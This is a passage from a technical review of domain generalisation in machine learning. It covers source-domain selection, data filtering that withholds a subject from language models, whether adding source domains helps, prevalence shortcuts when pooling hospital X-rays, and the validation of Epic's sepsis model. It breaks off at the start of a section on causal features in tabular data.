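4. For a new target, compute this factor for every candidate source and choose the source with the highest value.

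The source chosen this way had a median gap of 1.37 points to the best source. Without adaptation, its accuracy was 6.8 to 8.7 points higher than the average source's. The 1.37-point gap would probably be larger for a new target, because the researchers selected the factor using measured gains from the same eight collections.

A much simpler rule, choosing a source with the same type of content as the target (handwritten characters for handwritten characters, for example), did almost as well, with a median gap of 2.41 points. The rule can't rank the sources when none matches, as with music notation, historical symbols and medical scans. An engineer building a chest X-ray classifier could apply it without any data from D by pretraining on other chest X-rays, whereas the factor score requires at least a few images from the target.

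### Language models with a subject withheld

Two studies from 2026 removed whole subjects from the training data of language models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) withheld medicine while trying to preserve related subjects such as biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text. A classifier marked medical words and word fragments, including those in documents on other subjects, and the models were not trained to predict them.

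The largest filtered models scored about the same as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. The effect grew with scale. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the more thorough version of the filter predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole medical documents, which leaves medical sentences in other texts, had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 30 times less computation.

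This is harder than transferring from photographs to sketches. A sketched dog has roughly the same outline as a photographed one, but text about history doesn't contain the information needed to work out the dose of a drug. The result shows that a model can be good at everything else and still lack knowledge of a subject that was left out of its training data.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, studied what a model can learn about a missing skill from the rest of its data. They trained chess models only on games in which no king was ever in check, then had them rank the legal replies in positions with a check. In 65% to 68% of games, the models ranked the move the human had played first, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on all games, so general chess knowledge was almost enough to choose among the legal replies.

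Another model was trained on chess games with checks, but never on predicting the replies to them. This was not enough for it to learn that a player must respond to a check. It put 48% of its probability on moves that would be legal only if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model.

Marosi and Antal also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on text from which they had removed 97% of the material on the programming language Rust. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, while a model trained on unfiltered text that was equally good at other text reached 76%. When they restored the missing text and continued training, the first model closed half of this gap with 2.1% of the training text that the second had needed to reach the same accuracy. This resembles the result with CLIP, where a model that had seen many photographs needed few drawings.

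Leaving a small part of a domain in the pretraining data can make that domain much easier to learn later. Chess models whose training kept 3% of the examples of replies to check later needed only a quarter as much further training to learn the skill as models whose training kept none. Reporting that sketches made up only a few per cent of a pretraining set therefore does not show that sketches are an unseen domain.

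## Experiments that vary the number of source domains

If an engineer adds 10,000 X-rays from hospital B to 10,000 from hospital A, the training set becomes more diverse but also doubles in size. Either change could explain a better result at the unseen hospital D. To isolate the effect of diversity, the engineer has to compare 10,000 X-rays from A with a mixture of 5,000 from A and 5,000 from B. Many experiments don't control for size in this way. Wang, Bai and colleagues, for instance, give no indication that they did when they tested one to six source styles.

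The answer also depends on which single source the mixture is compared with. Suppose three models, each trained on one hospital (A, B or C), are right for 60%, 75% and 80% of patients at D, and a model trained on an equally large mixture is right for 77%. The mixture beats the worst hospital by 17 points and the average by about 5, but loses to the best by 3. The engineer has no labels from D and can't tell which hospital is best, so beating the average is useful. But if a model can learn something from the mixture that it can't learn from any single hospital, the mixture should beat the best hospital too.

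### Equal amounts of data

In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2026) made a size-matched comparison for mental workload. They recorded heart activity, sweat, breathing, pupil size and gaze from 83 people, and trained networks to tell whether a 40-second stretch came from a period of low or high demand. Between them, the participants did four tasks: driving in a simulator, playing two video games (*Overcooked! 2* and *Hogwarts Legacy*), and the n-back test, in which a person must notice when a symbol matches the one shown n steps earlier.

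Each task served once as the target. The researchers removed it from training and model selection, and they tested only on people whom the model had not seen. They then compared a model trained on one other task with a model trained on all the other tasks, cut down to the same number of examples. With two sizes of network, this gave 24 comparisons:

| Comparison | Change in AUC from using several sources | Statistically significant |
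|---|---|---|
| The single source was driving | +0.25 to +0.51 | 6 of 6 |
| The target was driving | −0.10 to −0.17 | 4 of 6 |
| All others | +0.02 to +0.03 on average | 2 of 12 |

Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the gains in the first row are very large, but they mainly show that driving was a poor source for the other three tasks. Against the best single source for each target, the mixture was significantly better in only one of eight comparisons, and it was significantly worse on driving. The amount of data hardly mattered, since training the mixed model on all the available examples instead of the reduced number raised its AUC by an average of 0.004.

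Driving probably stood apart because different signals indicate workload there. Pupil size alone gave an AUC of 0.80 on the n-back test and 0.79 on the games, but 0.64 on driving. Eye movement gave 0.70, 0.64 and 0.83 on the same tasks, in that order. The labels also differed, because low demand always meant resting in the driving data but included an easier level of the game in *Overcooked! 2*. The mixed model, trained on all the available data from the other tasks, scored 0.41 on driving, which is worse than guessing, so some of the relationships it had learned must have been reversed in driving.

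In the same study, Oppelt and colleagues trained a model on the complete dataset, which included other people's driving. It scored 0.845 on driving, while models trained on a single other domain averaged 0.484. This gain of 0.36 disappeared when driving was left out of the training data, so it is not evidence that more diverse training data helps.

A task left out of training can still share a good deal with the sources. The recordings came from two studies, one of driving and one of gaming, and each also included the n-back test. The AUC on *Overcooked! 2* was 0.72 when only that task was left out, but fell to 0.52 when the whole gaming study was left out. The second model had fewer tasks to learn from, but it also had no recordings made with the gaming study's participants and setup. Similarly, a hospital ward left out of training can share a good deal with the wards of the same hospital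 that are kept in.

Ailuro, Markov and colleagues (2026), in *More with Less*, did the opposite and removed sources. Their model answers questions about satellite and aerial images, writes captions, and finds or outlines objects. In their main training runs, skills with labels from more sources tended to improve more on new benchmarks. Improvement had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the number of sources and 0.14 with the number of training samples. But seven skills are too few for a firm conclusion, and the skills with many sources also tended to start from lower scores, which left them more room to improve.

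They therefore trained three more models with 2 billion parameters, each with fewer sources for some skills but the same total number of samples and training steps. These are the changes in the benchmark scores that the cuts should affect:

| Sources cut | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Detection from 19 to 9, outlining from 13 to 9 | Detection −4.4 and −0.3, outlining −0.6 and −2.2 |
| Questions on mixed image types from 5 to 4, on very high-resolution images from 3 to 1 | Mixed types +0.6, high resolution −3.3 |
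| Detection from 19 to 17, captions from 11 to 5, questions on mixed image types from 5 to 3 | Detection −2.2 and −0.3, captions −7.4 and 0.0, mixed types −8.1 |

Nine of the 11 scores fell, and the average change was −2.6 points. Scores for skills that kept all their sources rose by an average of 1.0. Ailuro and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the link between sources and scores.

Each mixture had only one training run, so the direction of this result is more convincing than its size. In the second run, a captioning score fell by 6.8 points with no caption source missing, nearly as much as the 7.4 points it fell when six of the 11 caption sources were missing. In the first run, the score for questions on mixed image types rose by 8.4 points although its sources were unchanged. The average loss also leaves out RSHR-Bench, another benchmark of questions about very high-resolution images,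 where the score rose by 3.8 points in the second run. Including it would make the average loss 2.0 points.

No test image appeared in the training data, but the benchmarks don't give coordinates, so it is hard to rule out that some test images show the same places as training images. The researchers acknowledge that the number of sources is only a rough measure of diversity, since two sources can be nearly identical.

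### When the amount of data is not clearly fixed

In *More Domains, No Gains?*, Tong, Shan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of source domains using graphs, meaning networks of linked items. Three of their six graphs linked papers by citations, one linked researchers by joint papers, and two linked products that people buy together. They pretrained models without labels on one to five of these graphs and tested them on another. Going from one source to five changed the accuracy of four existing methods by at most 0.63 points. The accuracy of their own method, FLO, rose by 1.37 to 6.31 points, depending on the target.

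FLO adds a second network to the usual training. The main model computes each item's features partly from those of its neighbours, while the second network uses an item's own attributes but not its links. Each network learns from the similarities between items that the other computes. FLO computes these similarities with a running average of each network's weights, so that a single source can't change them abruptly.

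Tong and colleagues kept the "pre-training budget" fixed as they added sources, but they don't mention matching the amount of data. Elsewhere in the paper, the budget is the number of passes through the sources, with one update per source in each pass. If it means the same here, the model with five sources had five times as many updates as a model with one. The extra updates would explain only part of the gain, because with five sources, extending training from 300 passes to 3,000 added at most about 1.5 points on one target and 0.6 on the others.

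FLO's gain also depends on its starting point. On one of the product networks, it reached 90.1% with five sources, about the same as the best existing method. Since it had gained at least 1.37 points, it scored at most 88.8% with one source, so the extra sources helped it catch up.

In these tests, the researchers excluded the target network from pretraining but then used its labels to fit a classifier. An engineer with no labels from hospital D couldn't do this. The results show whether more sources produce better features, which is a weaker test than predicting in the target without first training on its labels.

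For driving, Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, describe each condition by its scene, season, weather, time of day and the other road users present. They trained a small driving network on features from BLIP-2, a large pretrained model of images and text, and tested it in a simulator built from recorded drives. One version learned only from rural summer days with cars. Another added rural summer nights, and a third also added urban summer days. These are some of the success rates in conditions that no version had trained on:

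| Test condition | One source | Two sources | Three sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, summer day, animals | 63.6% | – | 87.5% |
| Urban, rainy summer day, cars | 80.7% | 78.7% | 93.1% |
| Urban, summer night, animals | 86.0% | – | 86.8% |
| Rural, summer night, animals | 86.2% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Rural, fall day, cars | 96.6% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| Rural, snowy winter day, cars | 99.1% | 99.4% | 94.1% |

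Adding rural nights to the training data raised the success rate in five unseen conditions and lowered it in seven, with an average change of −0.3 points. It even lowered the success rate on rural nights with animals. Each figure comes from 100 simulated drives of less than seven seconds, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the three versions were trained on the same amount of data.

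Another result from this study combines the effect of the number of drives with the effect of their content. Mallak and Maalouf report that increasing the number of recorded drives from five to 14 raised average success in unseen conditions by 11.8 points, but the five drives took place in spring and the 14 in summer. A model trained on five summer drives scored 52.4%, so the gain from more summer drives was 4.8 points. A model trained on a single autumn drive scored 51.5%, compared with 45.4% for five spring drives. These averages cover slightly different sets of conditions, because the unseen conditions differ between models.

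The evidence that adding sources helps is stronger in robotics. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (ICLR 2025), Fanqi Lin, Yingdong Hu and colleagues varied the number of training environments and objects separately from the number of demonstrations. Performance with new objects in new environments improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Beyond a certain point, more demonstrations in the same environment added very little.

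The company Physical Intelligence found a similar pattern in 2025 with π0.5, a model that controls household robots. Its researchers trained versions on robot data from between three and 104 locations, and set the training length so that every version processed the same number of samples. Performance in new homes rose with the number of locations. With about 100 locations, it approached that of a model trained on data from the test homes.

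These robots were trained on many more sources than the models in the other studies, and the sources resembled the targets more closely. A hundred homes are also much closer to random draws from one population than three driving conditions or three styles of picture are, so the theory that more draws reduce error applies better to the homes.

| Subject | Was the target left out? | Was the amount of data fixed? | Effect of more sources |
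|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | Yes, but related recordings often remained | Yes | Large gains over one poor source, losses on driving, little change otherwise |
| Satellite images | Yes, but places may overlap | Yes | Cutting sources lowered 9 of 11 scores |
| Graphs | Only from pretraining | No sign of it | At most 0.63 points for four methods, 1.37 to 6.31 for FLO |
| Driving | Yes | Unclear | Large gains in some urban conditions, small losses in most rural ones |
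| Robot manipulation | Yes | Varied separately | Steady gains with more environments |
| Household robots | Yes | Yes, in samples seen | Steady gains up to about 100 locations |

### Coverage of the target

The simplest explanation for the mixed results is that a new source helps when it resembles the target. The driving study fits this well. It tested the one-source and three-source versions in twelve conditions that were new to both. In the four urban conditions, success rose by an average of 11.6 points once the training data included urban days. In the eight rural ones, it fell by an average of 1.3 points. The urban test conditions shared the urban scene, the factor that had caused the most trouble, with the added source, even when the weather or the road users were new.

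Oppelt and colleagues tested this more directly by training on one of their two workload studies and testing on the n-back recordings of the other. When they also removed the n-back recordings from the training study, the AUC fell by a further 0.22 to 0.35 on the gaming study's participants and by 0.05 to 0.07 on the driving study's. A single source with the same task as the target therefore helped, even though the people and the recording setup were different. Removing it also reduced the amount of training data, but quantity had made little difference in their experiments.

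Coverage explains why the other tasks didn't help with driving, but not why mixing them made the results worse than training on one. A possible reason, which Oppelt and colleagues didn't test, is that a cue such as pupil size works in both the n-back test and the games but is misleading in the driving data. Training on several tasks where the cue works would make a model rely on it more. Salaudeen and Koyejo found something similar with coloured digits, where adding a third source with the colour shortcut in the usual direction made ERM less accurate on the reversed target.

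### Insurance against a bad source

Using several sources can also help when none of them is a good match, because a mixture limits the damage from a bad choice. The workload results support this benefit more clearly than any other. On the other three tasks, the mixture did far better than the driving source alone, but seldom better than the best single source. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found that the choice of source changed few-shot accuracy by 11 points on average, so a mixture can help a lot when there is no way to tell which source will work best.

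A drawback of mixing sources is that it dilutes the best one. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues showed this in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) by training CLIP models on six public collections of captioned web images, including Flickr photographs, Wikipedia pictures and stock images. No collection was best for every kind of shift. Combining collections did not necessarily make the model more robust, and tended to weaken the robustness gained from the best one.

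Later work put more effort into choosing individual images. In *DataComp* (2023), Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues held the training procedure and computation fixed and compared ways of filtering a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images. A model trained on the 1.4 billion images kept by their best filter was 3.7 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP model of the same size. This shows that a larger and broader pool can be worse than a selected part of it. Diversity may still be useful, since a filtered web collection still contains a huge variety of pictures.

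For an engineer, choosing the best source domains is harder than training on several to guard against a poor choice. Nguyen and colleagues could measure which collection suited which test, but nobody can rank data from hospitals A, B and C for use at hospital D without some information about D.

### Conflict and limited capacity

Sources may also interfere with each other during training, which is how Tong and colleagues explain why the four graph methods gained little from more sources. As training moved between networks, the loss of two of these methods sometimes jumped by 249% and 371% from one pass to the next. FLO's loss never rose by more than 6.6%. But the researchers note that a steadier loss doesn't prove that a model is learning more.

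Their other results suggest that conflict is only part of the explanation. They trained a version of FLO on five sources without the exchange between its two networks, which meant the averaged weights had no effect either. Accuracy fell by 6.0 and 2.6 points on two of the citation networks, but by less than 0.5 on the other four targets. The extra sources had improved FLO's accuracy by at least 1.37 points on every target. On those four, the simpler model almost matched FLO's accuracy with five sources, so protection from conflict can't have been essential. To measure the effect of that protection, the researchers would have to vary the number of sources with and without it.

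A small model might instead lack the capacity to learn every source well. Mallak and Maalouf suggest this explains the small losses in some rural conditions, and Ailuro and colleagues suggest that cutting sources for one skill left more capacity for the others. Neither study repeated the comparison with a larger model. Oppelt and colleagues used two sizes of network, and leaving driving out of training lowered the AUC by 0.48 for the smaller one and 0.47 for the larger. Capacity is therefore an unlikely cause of the failure on driving, though it could still matter where the losses are only a few points.

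Training time can impose a similar limit. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), researchers trained language models on artificial text and varied how many contexts each fact appeared in. With more varied contexts, the models were slower to learn facts in familiar contexts. The effect in new contexts depended on how the contexts were built. With some designs, a model needed variety to recall the facts at all, and the best amount of variety depended on how long it trained. A comparison that stops every model after the same number of steps, as the satellite experiment did, may therefore miss some of the benefit of diverse sources.

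## Adding a hospital: gains, harms and results at new sites

Pooling data from two hospitals can also do harm by creating a shortcut that neither hospital's own data contained. The cause is a difference in how common a disease is at each hospital, and such differences are normal. *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) covers twelve collections of chest X-rays from six countries, in which the share of images showing a mass ranges from under 1% to 12%.

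### How pooling creates a shortcut

Suppose pneumonia affects 20% of the patients at hospital A and 2% of those at hospital B, and an engineer pools 10,000 X-rays from each. A contributes 2,000 cases and B 200, so 91% of the pneumonia cases in the pool come from A. The hospital a patient comes from is therefore a strong clue in the pooled data, even though it doesn't help with diagnosis within either hospital. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.73.

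Now add a real sign of the disease. An opacity appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 5% of those without, at both hospitals. By Bayes' rule, a patient with an opacity has pneumonia with probability 80% at A but only 25% at B. If a classifier always outputs the more likely diagnosis, its accuracy depends on whether it recognises the hospital:

| Patients | Opacity only | Opacity and hospital |
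|---|---|---|
| A, with pneumonia | 80% | 80% |
| A, without | 95% | 95% |
| B, with pneumonia | 80% | 0% |
| B, without | 95% | 100% |
| Whole pool | 93% | 95% |

ERM favours the second classifier because it makes fewer mistakes overall, although it misses every case at B.

The second classifier's probabilities are still correct for A and B, so doctors at B could detect their cases again by lowering the cut-off. That remedy isn't available at a new hospital. If D has as much pneumonia as A but a scanner like B's, the classifier gives patients with an opacity a 25% chance of pneumonia when the true figure is 80%. It misses every case at D too, and the source data contain no sign of the problem.

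### Four collections of chest X-rays

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for this harm in four public collections of 100,000 to 243,000 images each: MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest. Disease rates differ widely between them; fluid in the lungs (edema) appears on 26% of CheXpert's images and 1.2% of PadChest's.

They used nine yes-or-no labels: seven diseases, "any of these" and "no finding". For each label, they trained one network on data from a single hospital and another on data from that hospital and a second, then tested both on new patients from the two hospitals. Twelve ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons, each run with three random seeds. They scored the networks by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy across four groups, the patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

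Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons (43%). Part of the benefit in the others came from having more images. When the researchers cut the pooled data to the size of the first hospital's, the share of declines rose to 51%. The added hospital was also one of the two test hospitals, so its data made the training set more like the test set, and none of the harm came from testing on a hospital missing from the training data.

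To test whether the shortcut was responsible, Compton and colleagues compared the patients the shortcut classifies correctly with those it gets wrong. In the example above, it is right about A's sick patients and B's healthy ones, and wrong about the rest. A network that starts to use the shortcut should become more accurate on the first group and less accurate on the second, and this happened in 37 of the 47 declines. In 44 of the 47, the group with the lowest accuracy was one that the shortcut misclassifies, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the same was true of 92 of all 108 comparisons.

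A linear classifier fitted to the networks' internal features could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly, even hospitals the network had never trained on, while the same features gave only 70–80% accuracy on disease. Another network, which saw only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each image, distinguished MIMIC and CheXpert from NIH and PadChest 99.6% of the time. Tissue slides may pose a similar problem, since *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that large pretrained pathology models are sensitive to which centre a slide came from.

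For most diseases, the rarer the disease was at the added hospital relative to the first, the worse the result. A regression on this ratio and the disease gave predictions that correlated at 0.57 with the actual changes. Adding a hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but seldom with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so a network gains less from recognising the hospital.

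Some of the measured harm may come from the choice of cut-off. Median worst-group accuracy was 36% for cardiomegaly and 16% for pneumonia, so the networks typically misclassified most patients in their worst group. Adjusting the cut-off after pooling would recover B's missed cases in the worked example, but the study does not mention doing this.

*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) found the same kind of loss. A model trained only on NLBSD, a collection of screening images, had a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.66 each. Adding one outside collection to the training data lowered performance, and adding two lowered it most. At the same cut-off, sensitivity fell to between 0.53 and 0.55, while specificity barely changed. The outside collections contained a higher share of abnormal images, so a model that recognised NLBSD images could have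 learned to rate them as more likely to be normal. The paper attributes the loss to domain shift and negative transfer, in which training on one domain makes a model worse in another, but this prevalence shortcut would also produce the same pattern.

### Balancing the disease rates

As a remedy, Compton and colleagues made the disease equally common at both hospitals by discarding images of healthy patients from the hospital with the lower rate. The balanced pool did better than the unbalanced one in 45 of the 47 comparisons where pooling had done harm, but it also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those. Across all 108 comparisons, the share in which adding a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy fell from 43% to 27%.

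Balancing discards a lot of data. In the worked example, B has 200 patients with pneumonia, so it can keep only 800 of its 9,800 healthy ones and loses 90% of its X-rays. When the training set size was held fixed, balancing worked much better, with declines in only 16% of comparisons, against 51% without it. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where ordinary pooling had helped. Weighting the images differently would avoid discarding data, but Compton and colleagues did not test this.

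Balancing can also fail in a way that more data would not fix, because it makes hospital and disease independent in the pool as a whole but not necessarily among images that look alike. Suppose half the patients at each hospital have pneumonia, and B's scanner makes images hazier. At A, 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones have a hazy X-ray, compared with 95% and 60% at B. A hazy image then means an 80% chance of pneumonia at A and 61% at B. A network that cannot identify which hospital a hazy image came from will estimate 69%, which is too low for A and too high for B.

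Compton and colleagues found a hint of this with atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. Balancing failed most often for that label, and the hospital was also hardest to predict from the network's features, with 93% accuracy compared with 99% for other labels. This is only one disease, so it is weak evidence for the explanation.

### Choosing which hospital to add

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, asked whether an engineer could predict which hospital's data would help. They used intensive care records from 12 US hospitals to predict which patients would die, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients per hospital. Adding data from hospital 443 raised a logistic regression model's AUC by 0.08 at hospital 243 and lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

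They explain this as a trade-off between the amount of data and its distance from the target. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients of its own, at a distance of 0.1 from its future patients, and adds 9,000 from elsewhere at a distance of 0.5. If the combined distance is the weighted average, it rises to 0.46. The extra patients reduce random error but pull the model towards a different population.

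The rule that Shen and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell the candidate hospital's records from those of the hospital where the model will be used.
2. Apply it to the candidate's records and average the probability it gives that they came from the candidate. A score near 0.5 means that the two hospitals are hard to tell apart, and a score near 1 means that they differ a lot.
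3. Add the hospitals with the lowest scores first.

A model trained on one hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842 there. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. An equally large sample drawn from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. These differences are small, and each test set of 400 patients contained at most a few dozen deaths, since death rates were mostly between 5% and 10%.

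The rule is also a rough guide. The score correlated at −0.30 with how well a model trained on one hospital did at another, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates were no better at predicting this, and none had a significant correlation. The effect of adding hospitals also depends on the model. A neural network improved slightly at hospital 443 even with the three least similar hospitals added. A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee better results for every group of patients. Adding the three most similar hospitals raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 58% to 83% at one hospital, but lowered it from 75% to 50% at another.

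*Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports a similar pattern in medical image segmentation, where a model outlines structures in an image. The researchers added a second collection of images to a small one. Performance peaked with half the new collection, when the two sets of data were more alike, and dipped with all of it.

An engineer with no data from hospital D can't compute the score. Unlabelled records would be enough, because Shen and colleagues found that leaving out the outcomes made no difference to the correlation, but using records from D turns the problem into domain adaptation. The rule may also be of little use for X-rays, because if a network can tell any two hospitals apart almost perfectly, every candidate will score close to 1.

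### Results at hospitals left out of training

Compton et al. and Shen et al. both tested at hospitals that had contributed training data. The clearest evidence on the prevalence shortcut at an unseen hospital still comes from Zech et al., who varied the pneumonia rates at two source systems, Mount Sinai and NIH, and tested at Indiana. The AUC at Indiana was 0.732 when the rates were equal and 0.641 when they were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH. Models trained on the four unequal sets all did worse at Indiana than the model trained on the balanced set, although the margins of error are wide.

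More recent studies compare pooled training with each source separately. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) trained five kinds of network to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, on two collections and tested them on one left out. Yesil (2026), in *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care*, summarises a study that used public datasets to build a model of risk in pregnancy and tested it on 382 records from three Nigerian hospitals. These are the AUCs at the unseen sites, with those of Zech and colleagues for comparison:

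| Task | Worst single source | Best single source | Pooled sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, Indiana | 0.725 | 0.756 | 0.815 |
| Glaucoma, held-out collections | 0.661 | 0.743 | 0.695 |
| Risk in pregnancy, Nigeria | 0.816 | 0.920 | 0.865 |

In the two newer studies, as with mental workload, pooling sources protected against picking a bad one but scored about 0.05 lower than training on the best one. Pooling could not help where no source was informative. On G1020, one of the glaucoma collections, pooled and single-source networks all scored between 0.49 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

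Results were more favourable in intensive care. In *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023) used 334,812 stays from one Dutch database (AUMCdb), one Swiss (HiRID) and two American (eICU and MIMIC). They predicted death, acute kidney injury and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model trained on three databases usually did about as well on the fourth as the best single-source model.

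The gap between pooled models and locally trained ones varied. For sepsis, the pooled model had an AUC of 0.79 on MIMIC, compared with 0.82 for a model trained on MIMIC. For kidney injury on HiRID, the AUCs were 0.68 and 0.83. Pooled models also frequently overestimated risk. Death rates ranged from 5.5% in eICU to 15.8% in AUMCdb, so a model can rank a new hospital's patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities.

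Rockenschaub and colleagues also tried five specialised methods (CORAL, V-REx, Fishr, MLDG and Group DRO). None beat ERM consistently. V-REx produced the largest gain, raising the AUC for kidney injury on HiRID from 0.683 to 0.754, but it lowered the AUC for the same task on the other three databases by 0.05 to 0.15. Group DRO was significantly better than ERM in two of 12 tests and never significantly worse.

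The number of hospitals may explain why some studies find that ordinary models already transfer well to new ones. Earlier researchers found this when they split eICU, which covers 208 hospitals, by US region. Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest that with so many hospitals, almost any new one resembles at least one in the training data.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure at a new hospital involved a commercial model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Epic Systems, which supplies health records software to more than half of US hospitals, built the model on data from three health systems and released it in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

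*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

Much of this gap may come from how sepsis was defined and which scores were counted, rather than from the change of hospital. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore partly learned to predict what doctors already suspected. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores produced after treatment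 began. Nobody reported how the model would have done at its original hospitals under the same rules. Later tests elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare them, the researchers chose a cut-off for each system that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

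| Health system | AUC | Cut-off (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

The new version performed better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Each health system had first fine-tuned the new model on its own past patients, so this was not a test of domain generalisation. Epic had also changed the type of model and addressed earlier problems with its design, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from local data. Its researchers say they cannot comment on how the model performs without fine-tuning.

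Even after fine-tuning, a cut-off chosen at one site did not carry over to another. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the model works better on infections patients already have when they arrive than on those that develop in hospital, which are more complex. This fits the higher AUCs at Emory and MetroHealth, where more cases began in the emergency department.

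### Patients, equipment, labels and time

When a model does worse at a new hospital, several things have usually changed together. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) applied a model trained on MIMIC, without retraining, to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The patients and treatment practices were different, and so was the definition of sepsis, because the Berlin data had no laboratory cultures and the researchers had to infer infections from antibiotic treatment. The scoring method also mattered, since the same model's AUC on the same Berlin data was 0.61 with one prediction per patient, six hours before onset.

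A stable score can also hide a failure to transfer. In the study by Rockenschaub and colleagues, a sepsis model trained on eICU had an AUC of 0.75 there and 0.77 on MIMIC, but a model trained on MIMIC reached 0.82 on MIMIC. MIMIC's patients were therefore easier to predict, and the eICU model did worse on them than a locally trained model. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a comparison model on the new hospital's own data when there is enough. This separates the difficulty of the patients from the failure to transfer, but it does not show whether scanners, treatment or labels caused the failure.

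Once a hospital is using a model, its alerts can affect the labels. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the sepsis definition that Wong, Currey and colleagues used. The model could then look more accurate because it changed what doctors did. Overall sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four sites, which is some reassurance.

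The effect of time is just as hard to isolate. In the pneumonia study, NIH's images date from 1992 to 2015 and Mount Sinai's from 2009 to 2016, while Indiana's carry no dates. Software had also labelled Mount Sinai's images more liberally, counting pneumonia as present when a radiologist only mentioned it as possible. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to leave the ward for an X-ray, whereas all of Indiana's were outpatients.

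Even within one hospital, disease rates can vary with the equipment used. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart without error. Pneumonia was present in 41% of the ward images and 33% of the emergency ones. Training on Mount Sinai alone would therefore still have meant pooling two domains with different disease rates. Zech and colleagues noticed the difference in equipment only after looking through the images by hand.

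## Causal features tested on real tabular data

Causal features are easier to identify in tables than in images such as X-rays, because each column has a name, such as age or blood pressure, and research often shows whether it is a cause or an effect of the label. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, used such tables to test the causal argument directly. They trained some models only on likely causes and others on every available column, then compared their performance in a new domain.

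### Sorting the features

The study covers 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, 14 of them from TableShift. Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task as follows:

- **Causal features** almost certainly influence the label, and it is hard to argue that the label influences them.
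- **Arguably causal features** include all the causal ones, plus any whose influence is plausible but uncertain or may run in both directions.
- **Anti-causal features** are effects. The label almost certainly influences them, and the reverse is hard to argue.

Some features fit none of these descriptions.

The diabetes task uses 1.4 million responses to a US health survey. The source domain is White respondents and the target is respondents of other races. The four causal features are sex, education, former smoking and marital status. Marital status is included because research links marital stress to the disease. Obesity, diet and exercise are only arguably causal. They affect the risk of diabetes, but a diagnosis also gives people a reason to change their habits, and insulin treatment can make them gain weight. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes are anti-causal.

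The number of features in each set varies widely between tasks:

| Task | Source domain | Target domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
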